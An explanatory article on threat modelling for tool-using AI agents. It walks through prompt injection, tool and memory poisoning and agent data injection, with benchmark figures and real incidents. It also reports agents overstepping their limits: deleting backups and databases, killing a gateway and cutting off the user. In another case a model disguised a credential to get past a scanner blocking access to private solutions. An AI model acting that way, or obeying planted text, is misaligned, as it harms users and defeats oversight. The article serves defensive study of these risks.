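# Threat modelling for tool-using AI agents: finding risks in what an agent reads and decides, before it acts

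## How does a tool-using agent work, and where can a risk be caught before it acts?

A tool-using AI agent is a large language model that acts through software tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model has finished the task. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can send emails or move money itself.

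Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what would prevent it. With agents, two moments deserve most of the attention because harm can still be stopped at both. The first is when the agent reads text from outside, and the second is when it has chosen an action that has not yet been carried out.

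### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. The program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, notes on the computer the agent is working on, and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

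The model requests a tool call by producing text that names the tool and supplies the arguments, and the harness, not the model, runs it. Before running the call, the harness can hold it, show it to a person or discard it. The harness can also intervene after a tool returns its output and before the model reads it.

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's email and bank account. A plumber's bill has arrived by email, and the user types "please pay the plumber". The assistant searches the inbox, opens the message, finds the amount and account number, calls the payment tool with them and reports that it has paid. This task is slightly adapted from one in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated offices, travel agencies and bank accounts for testing agents under attack. In the original task, the bill is a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the same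 banking environment is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's own account.

A little notation makes it easier to say exactly where a check goes. Let u be the user's request and s the standing material that the harness puts in the prompt before work begins: instructions, tool descriptions and any memory the agent has kept from earlier sessions. At step t the model works from a history h_t and proposes a tool call a_t, which is a pair of a tool and its arguments. Running the call produces a new observation, and the history grows:

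    h_1     = (s, u)
    a_t     ~ π( · | h_t )
    o_{t+1} = execute(a_t)
    h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Here π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next call given the history. For the plumber's bill, a_1 searches the inbox and o_2 is a list of messages. Then a_2 opens the right message, and o_3 is the text of the bill. Only a_3, the payment, changes anything outside the agent.

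The notation, with small changes, follows *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential version of the loop. *ReAct* prompted a language model to alternate between actions and written reasoning, which it called thoughts. A thought joins the history and can influence later steps, but it has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. This helps a defender, because bad reasoning does no damage outside the agent until it leads to a tool call. The paper's question-answering agent could only search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, so the worst likely outcome was a wrong answer. An agent with the payment tool runs the same loop but can do more harm.

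Each round of the loop has three stages. In the perceive stage an observation enters the history, in the decide stage the model chooses the next call, and in the act stage the harness executes it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses nearly the same division (perceive, reason, act) in its security guidance, and places the highest operational risk in the act stage because a failure there reaches real systems and data. AWS also holds that conventional security methods can largely cover the perceive and act stages, but that the reasoning stage needs something new. This looks too optimistic about the perceive stage. Conventional methods can establish that an email is well formed and comes from a certain address, but they were not built to detect a sentence in it that is addressed to the agent.

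### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software has had a version of this problem for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a field on a web page, such as the surname box, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. The well-known cure is a parameterised query. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the surname separately, so the database cannot treat the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

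Language models have no equivalent, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the plumber's email are all parts of that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes commands from material to be processed.

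Developers do add marks of their own. Codex, as Bolin explains, gives each item in its opening prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. Developers can also train models to favour instructions from some sources over others, or mark outside text with special markers. These measures make planted instructions less likely to work, but they only change how much weight the model gives the text, whereas a parameterised query makes the database treat the surname only as data. David C describes all such methods as laying a distinction between instruction and data over a technology that does not have one, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as SQL injection.

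A model does not obey everything it reads. In the 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents of the time in less than 25% of cases. But nobody can predict which planted sentence will work as confidently as they can predict how a database will behave.

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and instead plants text in something it will later read, asking for an action the user did not request. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. With the plumber's bill, it would be an email telling the assistant to send the money elsewhere. Attackers can also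 plant content that contains no instruction, such as a false account number.

For tool-using agents, the indirect form is more worrying. A user who attacks their own bill-paying assistant can mostly waste their own money, but if the assistant reads the user's inbox, any stranger can email it instructions to spend the user's money. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds privileges that the attacker lacks and the attacker gets it to use them on his behalf.

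### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who could harm it, how they could do it, and what would stop them. For the assistant, the first entry might describe a stranger who tries to take the user's money through the text of an email the assistant opens, and a rule that any new payee needs the user's approval. A full threat model has many such entries and a method for finding them.

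Harm can occur without an attacker. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and recommends identifying what is worth protecting before considering possible attacks. This seems right for agents in particular. If the assistant misreads 120.00 as 12,000, the user loses money just as they would in a theft, but someone who had listed only attacks would have missed the risk.

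A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party the system trusts less to a part it trusts more. The bill-paying assistant has one at the inbox, where a stranger's words join the user's request in a single history. It has another at the payment tool, where the model's text, possibly influenced by the stranger's words, reaches a bank that will act on it. Microsoft advises treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

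### Two places for a check

A risk can be caught at two points in the loop. An observation detector examines the observation o_t before the agent acts on it, and a decision detector examines the proposed action a_t before the harness executes it. Either detector can be a simple rule, a small trained classifier or a second language model. When a detector raises an alarm, the system can block the item, remove the suspicious part or ask the user.

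The specification for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents connect to tools that other people run, has long recommended both ideas. Model Context Protocol (2024) advises that the agent's side should validate tool results before passing them to the model, and should show the user a tool's inputs before making the call. Developers may not follow this advice, and "validate" leaves open how to recognise a bad result.

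Each detector has information that the other lacks. The observation detector reads the stranger's text directly but has to predict what the agent will do with it, and an email that discusses prompt injection or quotes an example may be harmless. The decision detector checks a definite action with definite arguments, so the attacker's phrasing doesn't matter, but the user's request may not specify enough to check those arguments against. "Please pay the plumber" contains neither an amount nor an account number, so both have to come from the email, the text that the system has least reason to trust. Comparing a_3 with u alone can therefore establish that a payment is in order, and perhaps that the payee should be a plumber, but not that the account belongs to this plumber. To check that, the detector needs an independent record, such as last year's payment to the same firm, or confirmation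 from the user.

*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies four places to check for risk: the user's query, the agent's plan, the proposed action with its parameters, and the observation. The paper argues against running every check at every step, because the delays add up over a long task and false alarms keep interrupting the user. In its system, the agent flags anything that looks risky and only then sends it for inspection, which the paper reports adds 8.3% to the running time. This saves time, but it relies on the same model that the planted text is meant to steer to decide when an inspection is needed.

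### What "before it acts" can mean

For most tasks, no system can catch every threat before the agent calls its first tool, because reading is itself a tool call. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of current benchmarks, reproduces an agent's attempt at the original bill-paying task, in which the first step is a call to a tool named read_file. Likewise, for the assistant with the plumber's email, no detector can examine the bill until a_2 has run.

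Before the first call, a detector can screen only h_1, which consists of the user's request, the stored memory and the tool descriptions. This screening is worth doing because memory may contain something planted by an earlier malicious email, and tool descriptions may come from outside suppliers and go straight into the prompt. The screening can go out of date, because a server connected through the Model Context Protocol can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, as Bolin notes. If the harness accepts the change, there are new descriptions to screen. All other checks must happen between calls, for example on o_2 before the model proposes a_2, and on a_2 before the harness runs it.

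Checking only the calls that change something is not enough, because a call that only reads can still give information away. To fetch a web page, the agent sends the page's address to the site, and if the address contains the user's account number, the site's owner has that number as soon as the request arrives. A search query can leak information in the same way. Screening the returned page, o_{t+1}, is too late, because the call's arguments, a_t, have already leaked the information. The protocol's specification gives avoiding such leaks as its reason for showing tool inputs to the user before the call is made.

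The harness also has to identify which tools only read. Under the same protocol, a label can declare that a tool is read-only or that its changes are destructive. But Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these labels are hints, which the agent's side must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's cautious default is to treat a tool without labels as able to make destructive changes.

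Checking before execution matters because many actions cannot be undone. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer once the recipient has withdrawn it. Deleted files can be restored only if someone kept a copy, and an account number sent to a stranger cannot be made private again. Reviewing the logs afterwards can show what happened and help prevent the next case, but it does not recover the plumber's money. Microsoft therefore recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Under that rule, the assistant would need approval to make the payment but not to search the inbox.

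### How to measure a check

Most detectors give each item a score and flag any item that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The attack success rate, which describes the whole agent rather than the detector alone, is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

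Debenedetti and colleagues measure this last rate by inspecting the simulated world after the agent has finished, to see whether, say, the money went to the attacker. Sometimes they try several attacks on the same task and count the task as compromised if any of them works, which is closer to the situation of a real attacker, who can send a second email. An attack that gets past the detector may still fail for other reasons. In their 2024 results, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that this is because weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect an agent's lack of ability rather than its resistance to injection.

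## What can go wrong when an agent reads?

Text from outside can mislead an agent with a planted instruction, such as the email telling the assistant to send the plumber's money elsewhere, or with a planted fact, such as a forged bill that differs from the real one only in the account number. An agent that obeys the email is doing the attacker's task instead of the user's, whereas one that believes the forged bill is still trying to pay the plumber.

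A careful reader has some chance of noticing a sentence addressed to an AI agent in an emailed bill, because it looks out of place. Rereading the email won't reveal a false account number, though, because it looks exactly like a real one.

Real attempts often combine the two. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text aimed at AI ad reviewers. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, the text included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, along with pressure to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a working ad checker. An example in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) relies more on false claims. People who wanted to run proxy software on Cloudflare's servers padded their scripts with thousands of lines,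 in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that the code was legitimate and harmless.

### Web pages

The owner of a website can write anything on it, and many sites also let strangers post reviews, comments or job advertisements. An agent that opens the page treats all of this as relevant to the user's question.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 12,075 planted instructions in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, contributors such as employers posting job advertisements 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Across the full data set, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code or the technical headers that a server sends with it. Whether an agent sees this hidden text depends on how its harness converts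 the page before passing it to the model.

The consequences depend mostly on the agent's tools. Sewani points out in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is a low-risk target, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a high-impact one.

A page can also mislead an agent when its owner means no harm. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which explains to AI agents how to install and use their software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that had moved, disappeared, never existed under that name or were otherwise out of date. Strangers could claim some of the abandoned names, so the researchers claimed some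 and put test code there. The first agent ran it within four minutes. When the researchers asked agents to build a project from a vendor's documentation, two OpenAI models ran the test code at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, on a medium setting, ran it 30% of the time. In one case, somebody had already claimed a name and put real malware there. The agents were following the vendor's own instructions, so searching those files for suspicious commands would have found nothing.

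### Emails and documents

Anyone who knows a person's email address can write to the inbox that the person's assistant reads. Outsiders also write many of the documents an agent reads, including job applicants and opposing parties in a lawsuit. The agent reads an email or a CV for information it needs for its task, and some authors exploit this by adding instructions for the agent. Search Engine Journal lists a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 CVs. It also lists a US case in which the court sanctioned the plaintiff for a filing with hidden instructions, and an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers used calendar invitations to open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment.

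In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an email summariser on ordinary emails and on emails containing hidden text, with the criteria for success set in advance. The hidden text hijacked the summariser every time. However, the summariser had no protection, so the result is weak evidence about products that have some.

The best-known case in a real product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal files by sending a crafted email to someone who used it. The recipient did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and according to The Hacker News, nobody reported real-world abuse.

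Unlike most email fraud, EchoLeak did not need the recipient to make a mistake, such as opening an attachment or typing a password into a fake page, so training staff to be careful would not have helped. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly notes that an attack on an assistant that draws on many sources of data may need no direct input from the user.

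### Tool outputs from a dishonest server

If the email service is trustworthy, a stranger who sends a message controls its subject and body but not the record of who sent it. An attacker who runs the server behind a tool, or has broken into it, controls the tool's whole output, and the agent takes that output as the true result of its call. If the bill-paying assistant looks up the plumber in an accounting service and the service returns the wrong account number, the assistant will pay the wrong person, and the output may look normal. Checking the bill against last year's payment would not help if the same server supplied the record of that payment.

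Most malicious servers seem to have been malicious from the start, not taken over later as the usual phrase "compromised server" suggests, so a defender has no clean earlier version to compare them with. Ox Security, a software security company, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including servers that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox observed. The article doesn't say 82% of what, but it must mean the servers that Ox flagged, since the figure would be absurdly high for all servers. Two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check which code is running.

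### Tool descriptions

A tool's publisher writes the description that goes into the agent's prompt, and the model can easily treat it as guidance from the developer. A poisoned description contains instructions that serve the publisher instead of the user.

A poisoned tool can affect the agent without being called, because its description is in the history h_1 before the first step. The description can also affect how the agent uses other tools. For example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction about payments, and the assistant might follow it when using the bank's legitimate payment tool.

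Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the servers it flagged, while 16% ran code during installation or loading. Among flagged "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code at those stages, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only components that Ox, which has a product to sell, already considered suspicious, so they don't measure how likely a randomly chosen server is to be poisoned. They do suggest that scanning the code alone would miss many bad components.

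### Long-term memory

Anyone whose text reaches the agent may be able to get something saved in its memory, and in later sessions the agent will mistake it for something it learned from the user.

Companies already try this as a form of marketing. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction. Because the text arrives as the visitor's own request, a check on tool outputs would miss it.

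The delay makes memory difficult to defend. Suppose the bill-paying assistant reads a stranger's email in March and saves a note that the plumber has changed banks. When the user asks it to pay a new bill in June, the note is already in s before the assistant opens anything. By then the user may have deleted the email, and unless the harness stored the note's source, there is no way to tell that the information came from a stranger.

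### Images and interface elements

A model that accepts images can read the words in them, so anyone who supplies a photograph or a scanned bill can plant an instruction in it. Because of this risk, Unit 42 put a notice on its own article asking AI agents not to extract text from its screenshots of real attacks.

Many agents that operate a browser work from a text summary of the page, in which each button has a label and an identifier. The model names an identifier and the harness clicks the matching button. Strangers' reviews and comments appear in the same summary, so the model has to work out which parts describe real buttons.

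### Agent data injection

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can get an agent to mistake the attacker's text for a record it has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email, a button on a page or the result of an earlier tool call. In these attacks, which they called agent data injection, the agent still keeps to the user's task.

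To define it, they separate the instructions I, from the developer and the user, from the data the agent collects. They then split the data into a trusted part D_T, which the tool itself generates, and an untrusted part D_U, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address belongs to D_T and the body to D_U. The attacker can only add some text D_A to D_U. With "+" for added text and "≈" for "gives nearly the same output as", the two kinds of attack are:

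    instruction injection:  LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A))  ≈  LLM(I + D_A, (D_T, D_U))
    agent data injection:   LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A))  ≈  LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical. In the first case the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in the second as if the tool had verified it. A user might guard against the forged bill by telling the assistant to accept bills only from the plumber's own address. Agent data injection, the second case, would get around this rule by making the assistant believe that the bill came from that address.

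The team demonstrated three attacks on released products:

| What the agent wrongly trusts | Products affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A button on a web page | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | While summarising reviews, the agent clicks "Buy Now" and makes a purchase |
| The author of a comment on a software project | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent runs a stranger's command on the developer's computer, believing it to be a maintainer's fix |
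| The record of an earlier tool call | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent merges malicious code into a project, believing it has already reviewed the change |

Asking the user for approval did not reliably prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but its message did not name the button. The coding agents showed the user their reasoning, which was sensible except that it relied on a forged record. A developer who opened the code change separately would have caught the third attack, but doing so would leave little reason to have the agent review it. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

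In tests outside any product, the attacks worked on all six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on structured records such as emails and calendar entries, and 33.3% to 100% on web pages. The team then ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 in an adapted version of *AgentDojo*, the set of simulated offices and banks. With no added defences, 49.1% of 108 agent data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary planted instructions.

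That gap probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The 935 instructions came from a benchmark that model developers have had since 2024, whereas none of them had seen the 108 new attacks. New instructions written specifically to attack GPT-5.2 might succeed more than 0.2% of the time. Still, the result shows that a model that resists planted instructions won't necessarily resist planted facts, and the same is true of most of the defences the team tried.

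The attacker also has to know how the agent lays out its data. This is easy to learn for open-source tools and harder for cloud services, though the researchers managed it for every product they attacked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix, shipped or planned. According to the same article, no one has publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

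### How common are these attacks outside the laboratory?

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers looked for well-known phrases used in prompt injection, had the Gemini model classify the hits and checked the results by hand. Most hits were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

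The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers with this figure, so the growth may be from a very small base. Google still expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about 8 pages in every million. Two further sources, which they searched specifically for injections, brought the total to 15,387. More than half of these (8,469) tried to make the AI system produce rubbish, such as random numbers. Thousands more were defensive, asking AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or trying to expose bots. Only 13 tried to steal information. The researchers also tested whether models obeyed such text when summarising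 a page. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. This was a mild test, though, because the models had no payment tool to misuse.

Both studies started from lists of telltale phrases and looked mainly at public pages, so they could not have found a malicious email in a private inbox. Their low counts are decent evidence that crude planted instructions on the open web have done little harm so far, but almost no evidence about planted facts, such as a false account number or a forged sender, which contain no telltale phrase.

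Forcepoint, another security company, published its scan in the same week as Google and described its findings in more alarming terms. Sewani, who wrote the report, analysed ten cases on live sites. One contained complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another was meant to route donations to a particular payment link, and a third was meant to delete what looked like a backup folder. But he calls everyone who wrote these texts an attacker, which seems wrong for several of them. One text is a request for a poem about corn, and another is a request to credit the site's author and insert the word "cows" in the summary.

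Sewani also infers organised tooling from identical wording on several sites, but copying is a simpler explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and the most common one is just a request for random numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

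Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for the purpose. These reports are evidence of intent, but they don't establish how many thefts have succeeded.

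The newest large measurement had milder results. The research group Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses from a September 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites whose headers contained text explicitly addressed to AI systems. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, only some of these were clear attempts at manipulation, and one was just a request to reply "meow". Another was an instruction to download and run a program, but a research project had set it up as a trap, and the program was a legitimate security scanner.

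## What can go wrong when an agent decides?

An agent can choose a harmful tool call even when everything it has read is true and harmless. It can adopt an attacker's goal, pick the wrong tool or one more powerful than the task needs, give the right tool the wrong arguments, or do more than the user authorised. It can also make a series of calls that are each defensible but do harm together. These failures overlap. For example, an assistant that pays a stranger because of a planted email has both adopted an attacker's goal and done more than its user authorised.

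### Serving an attacker's goal

An assistant that obeys a stranger's email is the confused deputy described earlier, using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the stranger asked the bank directly for the user's money, the bank would refuse. When the assistant makes the payment for him, the bank receives a valid request from a program the user has authorised.

Ordinary access control doesn't help, because it checks which program is making the request, and the request comes from the right program. The bank would need to know whose wishes the program is carrying out, and the tool call doesn't contain that information. For *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), one author matched each of the 45 attack tasks in two benchmarks, including *AgentDojo*, with an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same action. An attacker might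 want the user's password changed, but so might a user whose password has leaked. Even sending the user's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application.

Some of these innocent explanations are unlikely, and a check that can also read the user's request can reject many of them. For example, if the user asked the agent to pay a plumber, they were probably not applying for a visa. But a rule based on the action alone has to either allow the attack or forbid the legitimate use.

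Attackers can also forge permission. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes attacks in which a text implies an approval that nobody gave, and the agent treats it as real permission to act. Delegation between agents creates a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent starts a second to do part of the work, the second receives its instructions where a user's message would go. If an attacker has hijacked the first agent, the second will mistake the attacker's task for the user's request.

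### The wrong tool or the wrong arguments

Many bad decisions are more mundane. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 tasks involving calendars, email, customer service and similar office work. In 182 tasks, they altered a tool's output, for example by removing data or planting an instruction. Each task had a single correct sequence of calls, which let them sort the agents' failures into five types. The table shows the range of each type's share across the six models and three harnesses.

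| Failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a required call | Creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts | 35.5% to 57.2% |
| Repeating an unsuitable call | Calling the same tool again in the hope of a different result | 20.2% to 32.2% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | Looking up free slots when the task requires a check for conflicts | 12.5% to 25.3% |
| Wrong or missing arguments | Giving a date in a format the tool does not accept | 4.5% to 16.6% |
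| Calling tools in the wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible | 0.6% to 4.4% |

The best combination of model and harness scored 74.8 out of 100. Longer tasks were much harder, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 82.3 on one-step tasks and 51.2 on seven-step tasks. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

Many of these failures are harmless. A repeated search, for example, mostly wastes time. But the most common failure for every model is leaving out a required call, which is hard for a decision detector to catch because it examines the calls an agent proposes. If the assistant never compares the plumber's account number with last year's, the detector has no faulty comparison to flag. It has to detect the missing step when the assistant proposes the payment.

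Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to leave out tool calls, while weaker ones choose badly or repeat themselves. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, left out a required call in about 55% of its failures, nearly the same share as the much stronger GPT-5.2 Pro.

An agent can also give a tool an argument that is valid but wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The agent had chosen the right tool and a job that existed, but the job might have belonged to someone else.

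An over-powerful tool completes the task but also does something else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found stuck processes on the machine it was using. It issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, not just the stuck ones. The command timed out before it took effect.

### Exceeding what the user authorised

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old backup containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. All three would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

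They call such actions overeager and define them precisely. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Then, in the notation used earlier for a tool call:

    a_t is overeager  if  a_t is not in A,
                      and a_t changes something or reads something sensitive

The second condition excludes harmless extra steps, such as looking at an ordinary file, but it covers reading private keys even if the agent changes nothing.

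Users rarely spell out A, so the agent has to guess it. Claude Code never overstepped when the researchers' prompts stated what the user had consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed only that statement. Qu and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem, because an agent that is told the boundaries doesn't have to infer them. For users, it is also encouraging evidence that stating the limits works, at least when they can foresee which limits will matter.

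The harness affected the overeager rate more than the model did. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in the three more permissive harnesses. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a rate of 1.1% in one harness and 27.7% in another.

A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use situations built to bring the behaviour out, so this figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in everyday tasks. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent fell into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. They also cite real losses. A Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

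### Calls that do harm only together

Suppose the bill-paying assistant needs approval for any payment above 500. A check that looks at one call at a time would allow three payments of 400 to the same account, even though the user would never have approved the total.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such problems in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps and that can run commands on their computers. It divides an agent's work into five stages. The threats it lists at the decision stage include planted instructions that replace the user's goal, manipulation that leads the agent to choose a powerful tool over a safer one, and "intent drift", in which the agent gradually moves away from what the user wanted, even without an attacker.

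Their example of intent drift began with a user who reported a suspicious visitor to the system. OpenClaw examined the network connections, identified two suspicious addresses and noticed that its own gateway, the program through which the user reaches it, had weak security settings. It then took these steps:

1. It tried to block the addresses with a firewall, but the firewall tool was not installed.
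2. It tried to tighten the gateway's settings, but the file was outside the area where it had permission to write.
3. It tried to restart the gateway through the system's service manager, which could not find it.
4. It killed the gateway and tried to start it again by hand. The gateway did not come back, and the user lost access.

The user's original message asked OpenClaw to "completely eliminate" the risk, with "no need for confirmation". That is much broader than the "basic diagnostic security request" Deng and colleagues call it, and it arguably covers the attempted firewall changes. They also say that each step looked rational on its own, but the outage came from the single decision to kill the gateway, and a check on that call alone could have stopped it. The case is better evidence that an agent can read a broad request as unlimited authority.

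The proposed remedy is to require explicit confirmation for firewall changes and restarts. The user had waived confirmation in advance, so the rule would have worked only if it overrode the waiver. Overriding it seems right for an action that can cut off the user's only means of telling the agent to stop.

A second case from OpenAI comes closer to a harmful sequence. A model working on a problem found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve these private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential in the command. The model then disguised the credential, and the scanner no longer detected it. Each part looked unremarkable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed an attempt to get at private work. However, the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the scanner.

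### Four causes of the same bad call

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: a planted instruction, an honest mistake, overeagerness, and a model with aims of its own. Any of them can produce the same tool call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, and the assistant proposes to pay an electrician whose bill the user is disputing. The electrician may have hidden an instruction in an email. The assistant may have confused the two tradesmen. It may have found the electrician's overdue bill while searching the inbox and decided to settle it as a favour. Or its training may have given it a drive to clear unpaid bills whether or not the user wants them paid. An overeager assistant doing a favour would stop if it knew the user objected, whereas one with its own aim of clearing bills would look for another way to pay.

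In practice, the categories overlap. Anthropic lists the deletion of shared code branches after "a misinterpreted instruction" as a case of overeagerness, though it could just as well be an honest mistake. When it published the post, Anthropic said it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice, though it tests for this before each release.

A defence that looks only for attackers might catch the first cause, but it would miss the other three. In those cases the electrician's email is an ordinary bill, so even a perfect observation detector would find nothing suspicious. A decision detector that compares the proposed payment with "please pay the plumber" can flag the payment in all four cases, whatever the cause. Anthropic takes this approach, and tunes its check on tool calls towards overeagerness and honest mistakes because it has real examples of both.

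Attackers still matter. The software developer Simon Willison also separates accidental damage from prompt injection, and worries more about injection. He has good reason to, because an attacker chooses the damage and can try the same trick on thousands of users. The cause also matters after a tool call has been stopped. A confused assistant needs a clearer instruction, but one under an attacker's control may try the call again in another form.

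The four causes don't cover a user who asks for something harmful. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to such requests when they have access to harmless skills, the packaged instructions described earlier. The skills raised accuracy on legitimate work by an average of 10.3 percentage points across five models and three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests on which agents took an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, but with skills it put the phone in and switched the microwave on.

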